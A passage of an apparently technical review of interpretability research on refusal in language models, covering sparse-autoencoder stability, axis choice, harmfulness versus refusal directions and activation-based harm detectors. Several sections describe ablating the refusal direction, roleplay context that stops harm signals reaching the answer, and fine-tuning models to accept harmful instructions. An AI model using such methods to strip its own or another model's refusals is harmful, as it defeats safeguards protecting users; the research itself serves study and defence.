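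Unlike a rotation, this method can use more axes than there are dimensions. Suppose every activation lies along one of three directions in a plane, 60 degrees apart. If we draw two axes along two of the directions, activations on the third need both axes. If we add an axis along the third direction, every activation needs only one. Turning the three axes by 30 degrees would make every activation need two, so sparsity determines the axes. But if the activations fill the plane evenly, every rotation of the three axes is equally good, and the result will depend on the random numbers used to start training.

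Researchers can test this by training several autoencoders on the same activations from different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two autoencoders to make the paired directions as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by W₁ and pairing by W₂ gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. Only 30% of latents were shared between autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no partner in the other eight.

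In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and compared only the directions in W₂. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, the figure most comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%. The table shows how the shares of stable and unstable latents vary with the type of autoencoder.

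| Type | Latents active at once | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (penalises large latents) | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| TopK | 32 | 62% | 5% | 86% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 10% | 89% |
| JumpReLU (learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 62% | 3% | 88% |

The most stable type here also reconstructs the activations least accurately, so getting stable axes may mean accepting a poorer description of the data. Longer training improves stability up to a point, but in the TopK version with 64 active latents, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

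Allowing more active latents makes the axes less stable, as we would expect from the assumption of sparsity. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that on Pythia-70m, 64% of latents recurred in both other seeds with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Most latents in the last version had almost stopped firing, but even among those still in use, only about 16% recurred. All these studies trained the autoencoders on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this makes the latents easier to match, so the shares might be lower with independent samples of text.

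Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, since a direction with close neighbours seems easier to replace with a mixture of them. The crowded latents may only have been matching a neighbour of their true counterpart, but the firing patterns are evidence against this. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03.

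A larger autoencoder also gives less stable axes. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained from different seeds share a smaller fraction of their latents as the number of latents grows. They also note that a large autoencoder can replace one general latent with several specific ones, so the number of refusal latents partly reflects the size the researcher chose.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents span a similar subspace from seed to seed, even though their individual directions change, so these latents aren't simply noise. To see how this could happen, they built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is another example of rotational indeterminacy. If several aspects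 of refusal share a subspace of two or three dimensions, a sparse autoencoder may not be able to separate them reliably. This problem affects claims about single latents more than experiments that ablate a large group of refusal latents, because the group's subspace may recur even if its members don't.

Readable descriptions don't solve the problem either. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe what each latent responds to, then scored how well each description predicted where the latent fires. One latent's description scored 0.865, but that latent had no counterpart in the other autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialized GPT-2. Few of the latents were stable, yet many had descriptions that scored well.

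### The model's own coordinates and vocabulary

The residual stream's own coordinates would be a convenient choice of axes. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates at a typical layer. Randomly rotating the activations removed these extreme values, so they belong to particular coordinates.

However, the model doesn't need these extreme values. Elhage and colleagues also trained models in which a fixed random rotation separated the coordinates of the residual stream from those that the layers used. These models learned just as well, and their residual streams had no extreme values. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of the Adam training algorithm that does its rescaling in a rotated set of coordinates, which almost eliminated the extreme values. *S2D* (2026) reviews this work and concludes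 that the size of the extreme values is mostly an artefact of training.

There is subtler evidence that single coordinates matter. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that similar patterns of response recur along single coordinates in independently trained models. The effect is weaker than in vision networks, whose coordinates are much closer to the best axes. The evidence also concerns only whether a coordinate carries more information about some target than a random direction does. A coordinate can do this while responding to a mixture of unrelated things, so naming it might not be justified even if it recurs in every model.

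The vocabulary provides axes that have names. At the last layer, the model scores each token by multiplying the activation by a vector for that token (its unembedding vector). *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) extends this to earlier layers. When directions were computed separately for each layer, moving along a token's direction raised that token's score more than any other's in at least 98% of cases. Using the same directions across layers worked less well.

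In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), Guda proposes using the vector of the token the model is about to produce as a reference axis. This vector lies 84 to 87 degrees from the axes along which prompts vary most. That is close to what chance would give, though Guda finds it striking. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 89 degrees from any one axis and 87 degrees from a subspace spanned by ten. The result still shows that the largest axes of variation carry little information about the next token, which is another reason not to name directions in order of variance.

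A direction from "Sure" to "Sorry" would have a clear meaning, and we could compute it without any harmful prompts. But it describes what the model is about to write, and a model may write "Sorry" because a request is dangerous or because it is incomplete, so we can more easily use the vocabulary to name the last step of refusal than the reasons for it.

### Perpendicular by which measure?

Many studies choose perpendicular refusal directions, but whether two directions are perpendicular depends on how we measure angles. For example, a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) are perpendicular because their inner product is 1 − 1 = 0. If we double the second coordinate of every activation and halve the weight that the next layer gives it, the next layer computes the same result, but the two directions become (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their inner product is now −3 and their cosine is −0.6, so they are about 127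 degrees apart.

Venkatesh and Kurapath show that such a change does not affect steering. If A is the matrix that changes the activations, steering along Av in the new model has the same effect as steering along v in the old one. But the change can affect ablation. In the original coordinates, ablating a leaves b unchanged. In the stretched coordinates, a is (1, 2) and b is (1, −2), and ablating a turns b into (1.6, −0.8), which corresponds to (1.6, −0.4) in the original coordinates. Two researchers could therefore ablate "the same" direction in equivalent models and get different activations. Such a change can alter the angles between directions but not the number of independent directions, so the rank of a refusal subspace is more meaningful than the angles within it.

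Park, Choe and Veitch point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023) that next-token probabilities depend only on products of last-layer activations and unembedding vectors. We can therefore stretch one and shrink the other to match without changing any probability, so the model's output gives us no reason to use the ordinary inner product. They propose replacing aᵀb with aᵀMb, where the matrix M makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman. They estimate M from the covariance of the unembedding vectors.

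This is a reasonable convention, but it assumes which concepts should be perpendicular. If we chose M to make harmfulness and refusal perpendicular, we can't cite the right angle between them as evidence that they are separate. One argument for the ordinary inner product is that most models rescale each activation by its ordinary length before a layer uses it. Rotations leave that length unchanged, but stretching doesn't, so a stretched model is equivalent to the original only if we change the rescaling step to match.

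### Varying two properties independently

A better way to avoid choosing axes after the fact is to build them into the experiment. Suppose that harmfulness shifts the activation by (4, 0) and a demand for a formal reply shifts it by (2, 3). A researcher writes equal numbers of prompts of four kinds, with these average activations:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No demand | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
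| Formal reply demanded | (2, 3) | (6, 3) |

Subtracting the harmless column's average from the harmful column's gives (5, 1.5) − (1, 1.5) = (4, 0), and the difference between the rows is (2, 3). The design recovers both directions even though their cosine is 0.55, whereas PCA would have returned perpendicular axes. If 90% of the harmful prompts but only 10% of the harmless ones had included a request for a formal reply, the difference in means for harmfulness would have been (4, 0) + 0.8 × (2, 3) = (5.6, 2.4), which mixes the two properties.

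These axes are named after the properties the researcher chose to vary. Choosing the properties removes the rotation problem as long as their effects add, as they do in the table, where (6, 3) is the sum of (4, 0) and (2, 3). If one property changes the effect of the other, the researcher again has some choice of axes. The names also don't guarantee that the model uses the axes separately.

Research on truth provides an example. Classifiers that learned to separate true from false statements such as "Paris is in France" often failed on negated ones such as "Paris is not in France". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two dimensions. Leaving aside the topic, the activation on a statement is roughly

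τg + τpq,

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction g represents truth in general, and q represents a part of truth whose sign depends on polarity, that is, on whether the statement is negated.

With g = (2, 0) and q = (0, 3), true affirmative statements are at (2, 3) and false ones at (−2, −3). A classifier trained on these learns the direction (2, 3). True negated statements are at (2, −3), so the classifier scores them 4 − 9 = −5 and labels them false. The first coordinate alone would have classified all four kinds correctly. In this example, training on affirmative statements alone fails because it can't separate g from q.

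However, we could describe the same plane with the axes g + q, for truth in affirmative statements, and g − q, for truth in negated ones. Both descriptions fit the four averages exactly, so summarising them as an average effect of truth and a correction for polarity was the researchers' choice. To justify preferring that summary, we need to test the axes on sentences that are neither simple statements nor simple negations. If g represents truth in general, it should separate true from false sentences there too. The other description doesn't predict that either of its axes would.

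### What a name needs

A named axis should first of all recur in new samples. Psychometricians measure this with Tucker's congruence coefficient. For two columns of loadings a and b, it is

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²),

which is the same formula as the cosine between two directions. By the usual convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 mean that the factors are fairly similar, and 0.95 or more means that they are practically the same. The threshold of 0.7 in the studies of sparse autoencoders is considerably looser. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, fewer latents counted as stable in every type of autoencoder, though the order of the types didn't change.

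In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a coefficient of 0.7 is far beyond chance. But once we know that a subspace recurs, a high coefficient for one of its axes is weaker evidence that the axis recurs too. Ignoring sign, two random directions in a plane reach 0.7 in 51% of cases, 0.85 in 35%, and 0.95 in 20%. In a ten-dimensional subspace, they reach 0.7 in less than 2% of cases. A study that finds the same refusal plane in two samples therefore has to compare its axes with random axes in that plane. Low coefficients are also ambiguous, because directions estimated from few prompts are noisy.

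A name should also predict cases that weren't used to choose it. Pan and colleagues' sixth direction could detect an imaginary scenario, a request for a friendly opening, or the combination. New prompts with only one of these features would distinguish the three names. Another jailbreak in their data may offer a partial test, because it also requests a friendly opening but doesn't use an imaginary scenario. They report that the model still refused other kinds of attack after they removed the direction. If those included this jailbreak, a request for a friendly opening can't be the whole explanation.

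Finally, changing the activation along the axis should affect the named outcome and no others. Measuring only the named outcome is not enough, as an experiment by Venkatesh and Kurapath illustrates. They repeated the steering for the five traits in their earlier comparison, this time adding a random perpendicular vector. The trait scores changed by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, and they conclude that behaviour can't identify the steering direction. But the added vector had a length of one, which may be small next to the steering vector. When they made the two equally long, the addition moved the scores for the next token by 85% to 105% as much as the steering had on Qwen2.5-3B, and by 54% to 84% as much on Llama-3.1-8B. The two interventions therefore had very different effects, and the trait classifier didn't measure most of the difference.

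They also estimated that most dimensions of the activations have no effect on the output, because only 57 to 139 of them varied appreciably. That estimate came from 200 prompts, whose centred activations can vary over at most 199 dimensions, and changing a dimension that doesn't vary among prompts could still affect the output.

Still, they are right that effects on behaviour can't identify a direction in the whole space. Each outcome has only one gradient, so even with five outcomes, small changes to the steering vector in at least 4,091 of the 4,096 dimensions have no effect on any of the five.

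Inside a small subspace, the same measurements can be enough to fix the axes. Suppose a refusal plane has already been found, and the gradients within it are (1, 1) for the refusal rate and (0, 1) for how harmful the model rates the request. Apart from length and sign, the only axis that changes refusal but not the rating is (1, 0), and the only one that changes the rating but not refusal is (1, −1). These axes are 45 degrees apart in ordinary coordinates. Stretching the coordinates can change that angle, but not which axes have these effects. A different pair of outcomes would give different axes, so the researcher still has to choose, but the choice is between outcomes that people can observe. The gradients must also be similar across prompts, because otherwise an axis that doesn't change the rating on one request may change it on another.

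## Does recognising harm separate from deciding to refuse?

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a difference in means between the two sets can't show whether a direction represents harm, refusal or a mixture of them. To separate them, researchers need either harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, or a way to ask the model about harm without also inviting a refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both methods on chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

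### Two positions and four groups of prompts

Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to close the user's turn and mark where the answer begins. Models refuse considerably fewer harmful requests without these tokens. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that refusal often forms at these tokens, after the model has read the whole request. They therefore recorded activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt.

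They used plain requests, with no attempt to disguise the harmful ones, and sorted them into four groups:

- harmful requests that the model refused
- harmless requests that it answered
- harmful requests that it answered
- harmless requests that it refused

Zhao and colleagues used the refused harmful requests and the answered harmless ones as reference groups. The model's mistakes were the harmful requests it answered and the harmless ones it refused. For each kind of mistake, they measured which reference group the activations were closer to.

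| Mistake | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless request, refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

At the last token of the request, the activations group by whether the request is harmful, even when the model refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one, but at the last token of the whole prompt they group by whether the model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also checked the neighbouring tokens and found that the last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

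This grouping shows which signal is larger at a position, but the other may also be present. Suppose that, at the end of the request, harm shifts the first coordinate by 4 and refusal shifts the second by 1. A harmful request that the model answers is then at (4, 0), which is 1 unit from the refused harmful requests at (4, 1) and 4 units from the answered harmless ones at (0, 0). If the shifts are instead 1 and 4 at the end of the prompt, the same request is at (1, 0), which is 4 units from the refused harmful requests and 1 unit from the answered harmless ones. It now groups with the harmless requests, although both signals are present at both positions.

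Zhao and colleagues raise another explanation for the result at the end of the prompt. A model may answer some harmful requests because it mistakes them for harmless ones. The activations could then still group by harmfulness, but as the model judges it. Observing activations can't rule this out, so the team turned to steering.

### The reply inversion task

The harmfulness direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, measured at the end of the request. The refusal direction is calculated the same way at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. However, steering along either direction made all three models refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate can't distinguish them.

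The reply inversion task adds a second measure by following the request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so a harmful request calls for an agreeable word where the model would normally give a negative one. Steering should push the answer towards "Certainly" if it makes the model recognise more harm, and towards "No" if it only makes the model more inclined to refuse.

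Asked about a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, the models normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". As an effect matrix, with 1 for a clear change and 0 for little or none, this is:

| Direction added | Model refuses the harmless request | Model says that it could cause harm |
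|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 |

Neither row of the matrix is a multiple of the other, so the matrix has rank two and a single quantity with proportional effects could not produce it.

But a single quantity with two thresholds could, as in the earlier example of refusals and warnings. The model might refuse at a moderate level of suspicion but need a higher level before it says that a request could cause harm. The zero is also less informative than it looks, because the models already answered "No" to harmless requests, and a direction that pushed towards "No" would have had no visible effect.

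Harmful requests provide a stronger test because the model normally answers "Certainly" when asked whether they are harmful. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a request about making a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No", as expected, but so does adding the refusal direction. If we count a change towards "Certainly" as positive, the refusal direction's row becomes (1, −1), because adding it makes refusal more likely and "Certainly" less likely. A single level of suspicion that raises both outcomes can't produce this result, wherever the thresholds are, so it is better evidence for two components than the original matrix.

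### Whether "No" is a judgement

The same reversal makes it harder to say what the refusal direction represents. The direction may make negative words more likely, whatever the question. This explanation is simpler than supposing that it makes the model judge a bomb harmless, which is unlikely because the direction also makes the model refuse to help with cakes.

Zhao and colleagues largely accept this. When a reader asked whether answering "No" counts as a refusal, they replied that "refusal" is mainly a functional name for the direction. They think fine-tuning trains models to decline with certain words, and that the direction elicits those words without a deeper decision to decline. They expected mixed results if the model could answer in its own words. It might decline the request without answering the question about harm, or it might still answer with something like "No".

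The harmfulness direction produces apologies in one task and "Certainly" in the other, so a habit of producing particular words can't easily explain its effect. Researchers could check this further by asking whether the request is safe, so that "Certainly" means it is. If the direction changes the model's judgement, the model should now answer "No". If the direction just favours "Certainly" whenever the model has to choose between the two words, the model should still answer "Certainly".

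The restricted format could also weaken the refusal direction's effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares open-ended questions with multiple-choice ones, where the model has to reply with a letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, refused open-ended questions engaged the refusal direction more than multiple-choice questions did. Removing the direction made refusal less likely on open-ended questions but barely changed the probability of the correct letter on multiple-choice ones.

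### Comparing directions at the same position

The low cosine in Llama 2 is between directions taken at different positions, so it is weak evidence that the two signals are separate. If a model stored harmfulness in the first coordinate at the end of the request, then copied it to the second coordinate at the end of the prompt, the two differences in means would be perpendicular even though they carried the same signal.

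In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by extracting both directions from the model's response as well as from the prompt. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of response: harmless answers, harmful answers and refusals. They got the harmful answers by ablating the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction in the response is the average for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers.

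Chua and colleagues describe harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B as sharing a single axis at layer 12 and separating by layer 27, for both the prompt and the response. For the response, the cosine between the two directions falls from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27, so they do become less alike. But a cosine of 0.45 is an angle of 63 degrees, so "single axis" is an exaggeration for the response.

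Qwen-2.5-7B shows the opposite change. In the response, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions rises from 0.42 at layer 12 to 0.69 at layer 27, which Chua and colleagues describe as closer to a single axis. At layer 27, the harmfulness directions in the response and the prompt have a cosine of only 0.31, and the two refusal directions have a cosine of 0.30. The two response directions are therefore more similar to each other than either is to its counterpart in the prompt.

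The cosine of 0.69 is more striking given how the two directions are calculated. The average for harmful answers is added in one and subtracted in the other, so the cosine would be about −0.5 if the three averages were unrelated and equally variable. A cosine of 0.69 means that harmless answers, harmful answers and refusals lie roughly along one line, in that order. For example, averages of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) would give directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. On this axis, a refusal looks like a stronger version of a harmful answer, perhaps because both are about harm.

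Across five model families, Chua and colleagues report that the harmfulness and refusal directions separate in the response at the layers they selected, while separation in the prompt varies and is weakest for Mistral and Qwen. They chose each layer partly for how well the directions separated, so the result shows that such layers exist but not that they are typical. When they fine-tuned models to activate both directions together on harmful prompts, the cosine between the two prompt directions rose in the trained layers, so whether the directions are separate depends partly on training.

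Other studies have compared refusal with harmfulness or a related property. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) kept harm constant by using only harmful prompts, 41 that the model refused and 29 that it answered. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared the harm direction in a multilingual model with the change in activations that accompanies refusal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared refusal with moral judgement (whether the model approves or disapproves of something), measuring both at the end of the prompt.

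| Study | Model | Comparison with refusal | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2 | Harm, at different prompt positions | About 0.1 |
| Chua and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Harm, in the response (layers 12 and 27) | 0.45 and 0.27 |
| Chua and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | Harm, in the response (layers 12 and 27) | 0.42 and 0.69 |
| *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* | One chat model | Harm, using only harmful prompts for refusal | 0.06 |
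| *Decided Upstream, Written Late* | A multilingual model | Harm, at every layer | At most 0.10 |
| Reblitz-Richardson | OLMo-3, Llama and Qwen (7–8B) | Moral judgement, at the end of the prompt | 0.10, 0.08 and 0.32 |

Most of these cosines are low, as we would expect for any two unrelated directions. A low cosine shows that harmfulness and refusal are not the same direction, but it gives little evidence about whether one affects the other. In the comparison that kept harm constant, for example, the refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the harm direction, yet the two predicted refusal about equally badly. Given one refused and one answered prompt, the refusal direction ranked them correctly 65% of the time and the harm direction 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

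The cosine of 0.10 between the refusal and moral judgement directions in OLMo-3 is what we would expect if the two were unrelated. Activations at the end of the prompt vary over only about 15 effective dimensions in this model, and in 15 dimensions, nearly 30% of random pairs have a cosine below 0.10 in size. Reblitz-Richardson goes too far in interpreting the result as active separation on the grounds that 0.10 is well below 0.41, which random directions exceed only 5% of the time.

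### Harmfulness as an input to refusal

A model could represent harmfulness separately from refusal and still use it to decide whether to refuse. Increasing the harmfulness signal would then affect both the model's judgement of harm and its refusals, while increasing the refusal signal would affect only its refusals. The reply inversion results show this pattern in the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), so they fit a chain in which the model first recognises harm and then uses that to decide whether to refuse.

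In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested for such a chain in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To find refusal latents, they took the ten in each layer whose directions were closest to the refusal direction, then kept the 20 with the largest estimated effect on how the response begins. They repeated this for seven categories of harm. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, while others appeared only in some.

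Suppressing the shared latents stopped refusals much more often than suppressing the category-specific ones, even on prompts from the specific latents' own category. In Llama, suppressing the specific latents alone had little effect. Yeo and colleagues think the specific latents represent harmful concepts, such as violence or drugs, and activate the shared ones, which control refusal more directly. If so, their design helps explain the result, because they held the shared latents at their original values while suppressing the specific ones, which would have blocked any effect that passes through the shared latents.

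Next, they suppressed harm latents and measured how the refusal latents changed. They also measured the drop in the probability that the response begins with "I", as in "I cannot help".

| Model | Suppression of refusal latents (random latents) | Fall in probability of "I" (random latents) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.48 (0.05) | 0.71 (0.06) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 (0.19) | 0.37 (0.04) |

This is good evidence that the harm latents feed the refusal latents, but weaker evidence that the two groups are named correctly. A latent that matters in all seven categories could represent harm in general rather than refusal. Researchers could test this by running the reply inversion task on each group. Suppressing a general harm latent should make the model more likely to say that a harmful request is safe, while suppressing a refusal latent should not.

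If a separate later step turns the harmfulness signal into refusal, removing that step should stop the signal from producing refusals. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that without the attention heads that carry the refusal signal, even very large increases along a harm-recognition direction did not bring refusals back.

Refusal can also change without much change in recognition. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal harmfulness signal. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3, the refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, but the model's score on moral judgement hardly moved (0.73 against 0.75). Changing recognition, by contrast, normally changes refusal too, and the chain predicts this asymmetry.

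Reblitz-Richardson also tested what refusal depends on, using 42 pairs of matched requests. The test copied part of one request's activations into the other and measured how far the model's refusal and moral judgement shifted towards those for the first request. The copied part came from a subspace for moral content. As it was enlarged, moral judgement kept shifting, but refusal stopped changing once the copy included a single direction for harm. About three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral subspace. In OLMo-3, refusal therefore seems to depend on a fairly narrow sense of harm rather than the model's wider moral assessment. In a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, however, refusal depended on moral content more broadly.

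The moral subspace and the refusal direction also have different histories in OLMo-3. The moral subspace formed before safety training, and its versions from before and after that training had a cosine of about 0.76. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the base model. Estimates from separate halves of the data agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.99, so noise doesn't explain the low cosine. Safety training seems to have created most of the refusal direction, although the model already had moral content that this training could build on.

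### From the request to the start of the answer

Prompts that evade refusal often weaken the refusal signal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal intact, although some weaken both. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) examines where the signal is lost in three families of models. The researchers matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then measured the average difference in activations between them, with and without added context that often stops the model from refusing. They scored how much of this difference remained along its original direction when the context was added, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 meaning none.

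When the context removed a refusal, the difference kept a strength of 0.75 to 0.80 at the tokens of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the closing tokens, just before the answer. When the model refused despite the context, the strength at the closing tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that when the context removes a refusal, harm-related information is still present but no longer reaches the point where the model begins to answer.

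The high figure at the request is less informative than the low one at the closing tokens. The request is worded the same with and without the context, so activations at those words would differ between harmful and harmless requests even if the model no longer treated the request as harmful. Asking the model about harm, as in the reply inversion task, would better test whether it still recognises the harm.

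For the Llama and Qwen models, the system message changed along with the context, which could have affected the comparison. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with strengths of about 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the closing tokens.

Chowdhury and colleagues then replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B with those recorded when part of the context was absent. This reduced harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points on requests set aside for testing (95% interval: 49.6 to 62.6). Random groups of heads did not have this effect. So a small part of the model can strongly influence whether it refuses.

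However, they write that the results establish "causal influence, not RT mediation", where RT is their measure of the difference at the closing tokens. Mediation would mean that the context stops refusals by weakening this difference. The heads could instead affect refusal in another way, with the weaker difference as a side effect. To test mediation, researchers could keep the difference at its original strength while changing the heads, and see whether the effect on refusal disappears.

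Chowdhury and colleagues looked for routes between components. For one part of the context, changing a small network inside a layer had the same effect even when later attention heads were held at their original outputs, so the effect did not depend on those heads. Other tests of later components gave results no different from their controls. Shifting activations at the closing tokens restored refusals, but one of these shifts also increased refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. That shift may have made the models refuse more in general, without restoring the connection between harm and refusal.

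*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing weights involved in generating harmful content leaves a model able to detect and explain harm. It also reports a double dissociation between generation and refusal, meaning that impairing either one leaves the other intact. This is stronger than the evidence for separating recognition from refusal, most of which shows independence in only one direction. A direction labelled "harmful" may therefore represent producing harmful text instead of recognising it, particularly if researchers extract it from the model's responses.

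### Detecting harm from activations

If models recognise harm even when they fail to refuse, developers could use the harmfulness signal as a separate safeguard. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to identify unsafe content.

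Latent Guard flagged 75% of the harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 17.8%. This is one of Latent Guard's best results. Across all the types of request they tried, Zhao and colleagues describe it as competitive with Llama Guard 3 and better in some cases. A detector that flags everything would score 100% on harmful requests, but Latent Guard also did especially well on harmless requests that the models wrongly refused, so it isn't simply flagging more.

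More recent detectors combine information from several layers or train larger classifiers on internal activations. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes HERALD, which stores one direction for each layer. The paper measures performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. On OLMo2-7B, HERALD averaged 89.3 out of 100 across eight benchmarks. On disguised harmful prompts it scored 98.4, compared with 96.9 for the guard models. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reports that another detector, SIREN, is much more efficient than guard models that generate their verdict as text, and generalises better to new benchmarks.

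These results show that activations contain useful information about harm, but not that the model uses this information when it decides whether to refuse. A classifier can also do well on many benchmarks by recognising alarming vocabulary, without measuring any judgement by the model. Harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process, are a useful test of this. For catching harmful requests, it may not matter whether the detector and the refusal mechanism use the same signal, and the detector is more useful as a backup if they use different ones.

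### Whether harmfulness splits by category

Harmfulness may have more than one direction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. This fits with Yeo and colleagues' finding that some latents were specific to particular kinds of harm, while others mattered in every category. It also fits the earlier finding that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions with similar effects.

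*Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) fitted separate linear classifiers for narrower concepts within harmfulness on Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated much of the work on Qwen-2-7B. The resulting directions span a harmfulness subspace with one dominant direction. Steering along that direction nearly eliminated harmful responses on a set of disguised harmful requests, with a minor loss of usefulness. We can't tell from this whether steering changes how the model recognises harm or its ability to produce harmful text. The double dissociation described above suggests the second is possible.

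The harmfulness directions for different categories probably differ partly because of topic, which can contaminate a difference in means. Comparing harmful requests about weapons with harmless questions about weapons, and doing the same for fraud, would remove much of this effect. If the directions were then nearly the same, the model would have one harmfulness direction rather than a separate one for each category.

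Even with topic removed, cosines between categories could not settle how many kinds of harmfulness there are, because several correlated factors and one general factor can produce the same pattern, as with intelligence. Interventions could help if researchers measured the model's judgements of harm instead of its refusals. If steering along a weapons direction made a model say that a harmless question about fraud could cause harm, that would suggest a shared signal, whereas an effect only on its answers about weapons would suggest that the categories are separate.

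## Does the manner of refusing separate from the decision to refuse?

A model can decline the same request by apologising, by calling it unethical, or by claiming to be unable to do it. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a scheme that records whether the model complied fully, partly or not at all, what reason it gave (none, inability, its own rules, or ethics), and how it worded the refusal, including any apology or offer of other help. Two people who coded 100 responses always agreed on compliance and reasons, and nearly always on wording.

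Li and colleagues then applied the scheme to 16 models, with 200 harmful prompts each. Of the refusals, 70% cited ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% cited inability. Models differed greatly, with GPT-4o giving no reason in 92% of its refusals and Claude Opus 4.6 citing ethics in 92%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Developers can evidently change how models refuse without stopping them from refusing. However, comparing models can't show whether any one model represents the manner of refusing separately from the decision to refuse.

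*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad and colleagues, concludes that different refusal directions inside a model have nearly the same effect on whether it refuses and differ mainly in how they make it refuse.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues drew eleven categories of request from four benchmarks. CoCoNot supplies five:

- incomplete requests, which leave out something the model needs
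- indeterminate requests, which have no definite answer
- unsupported requests, such as transcribing audio with a text-only model
- humanising requests, which treat the model as a person
- requests with safety concerns

The categories of hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice come from SORRY-Bench. WildGuardMix and XSTest each supply one general safety category. For each category, the researchers computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones. They then steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B along the resulting directions.

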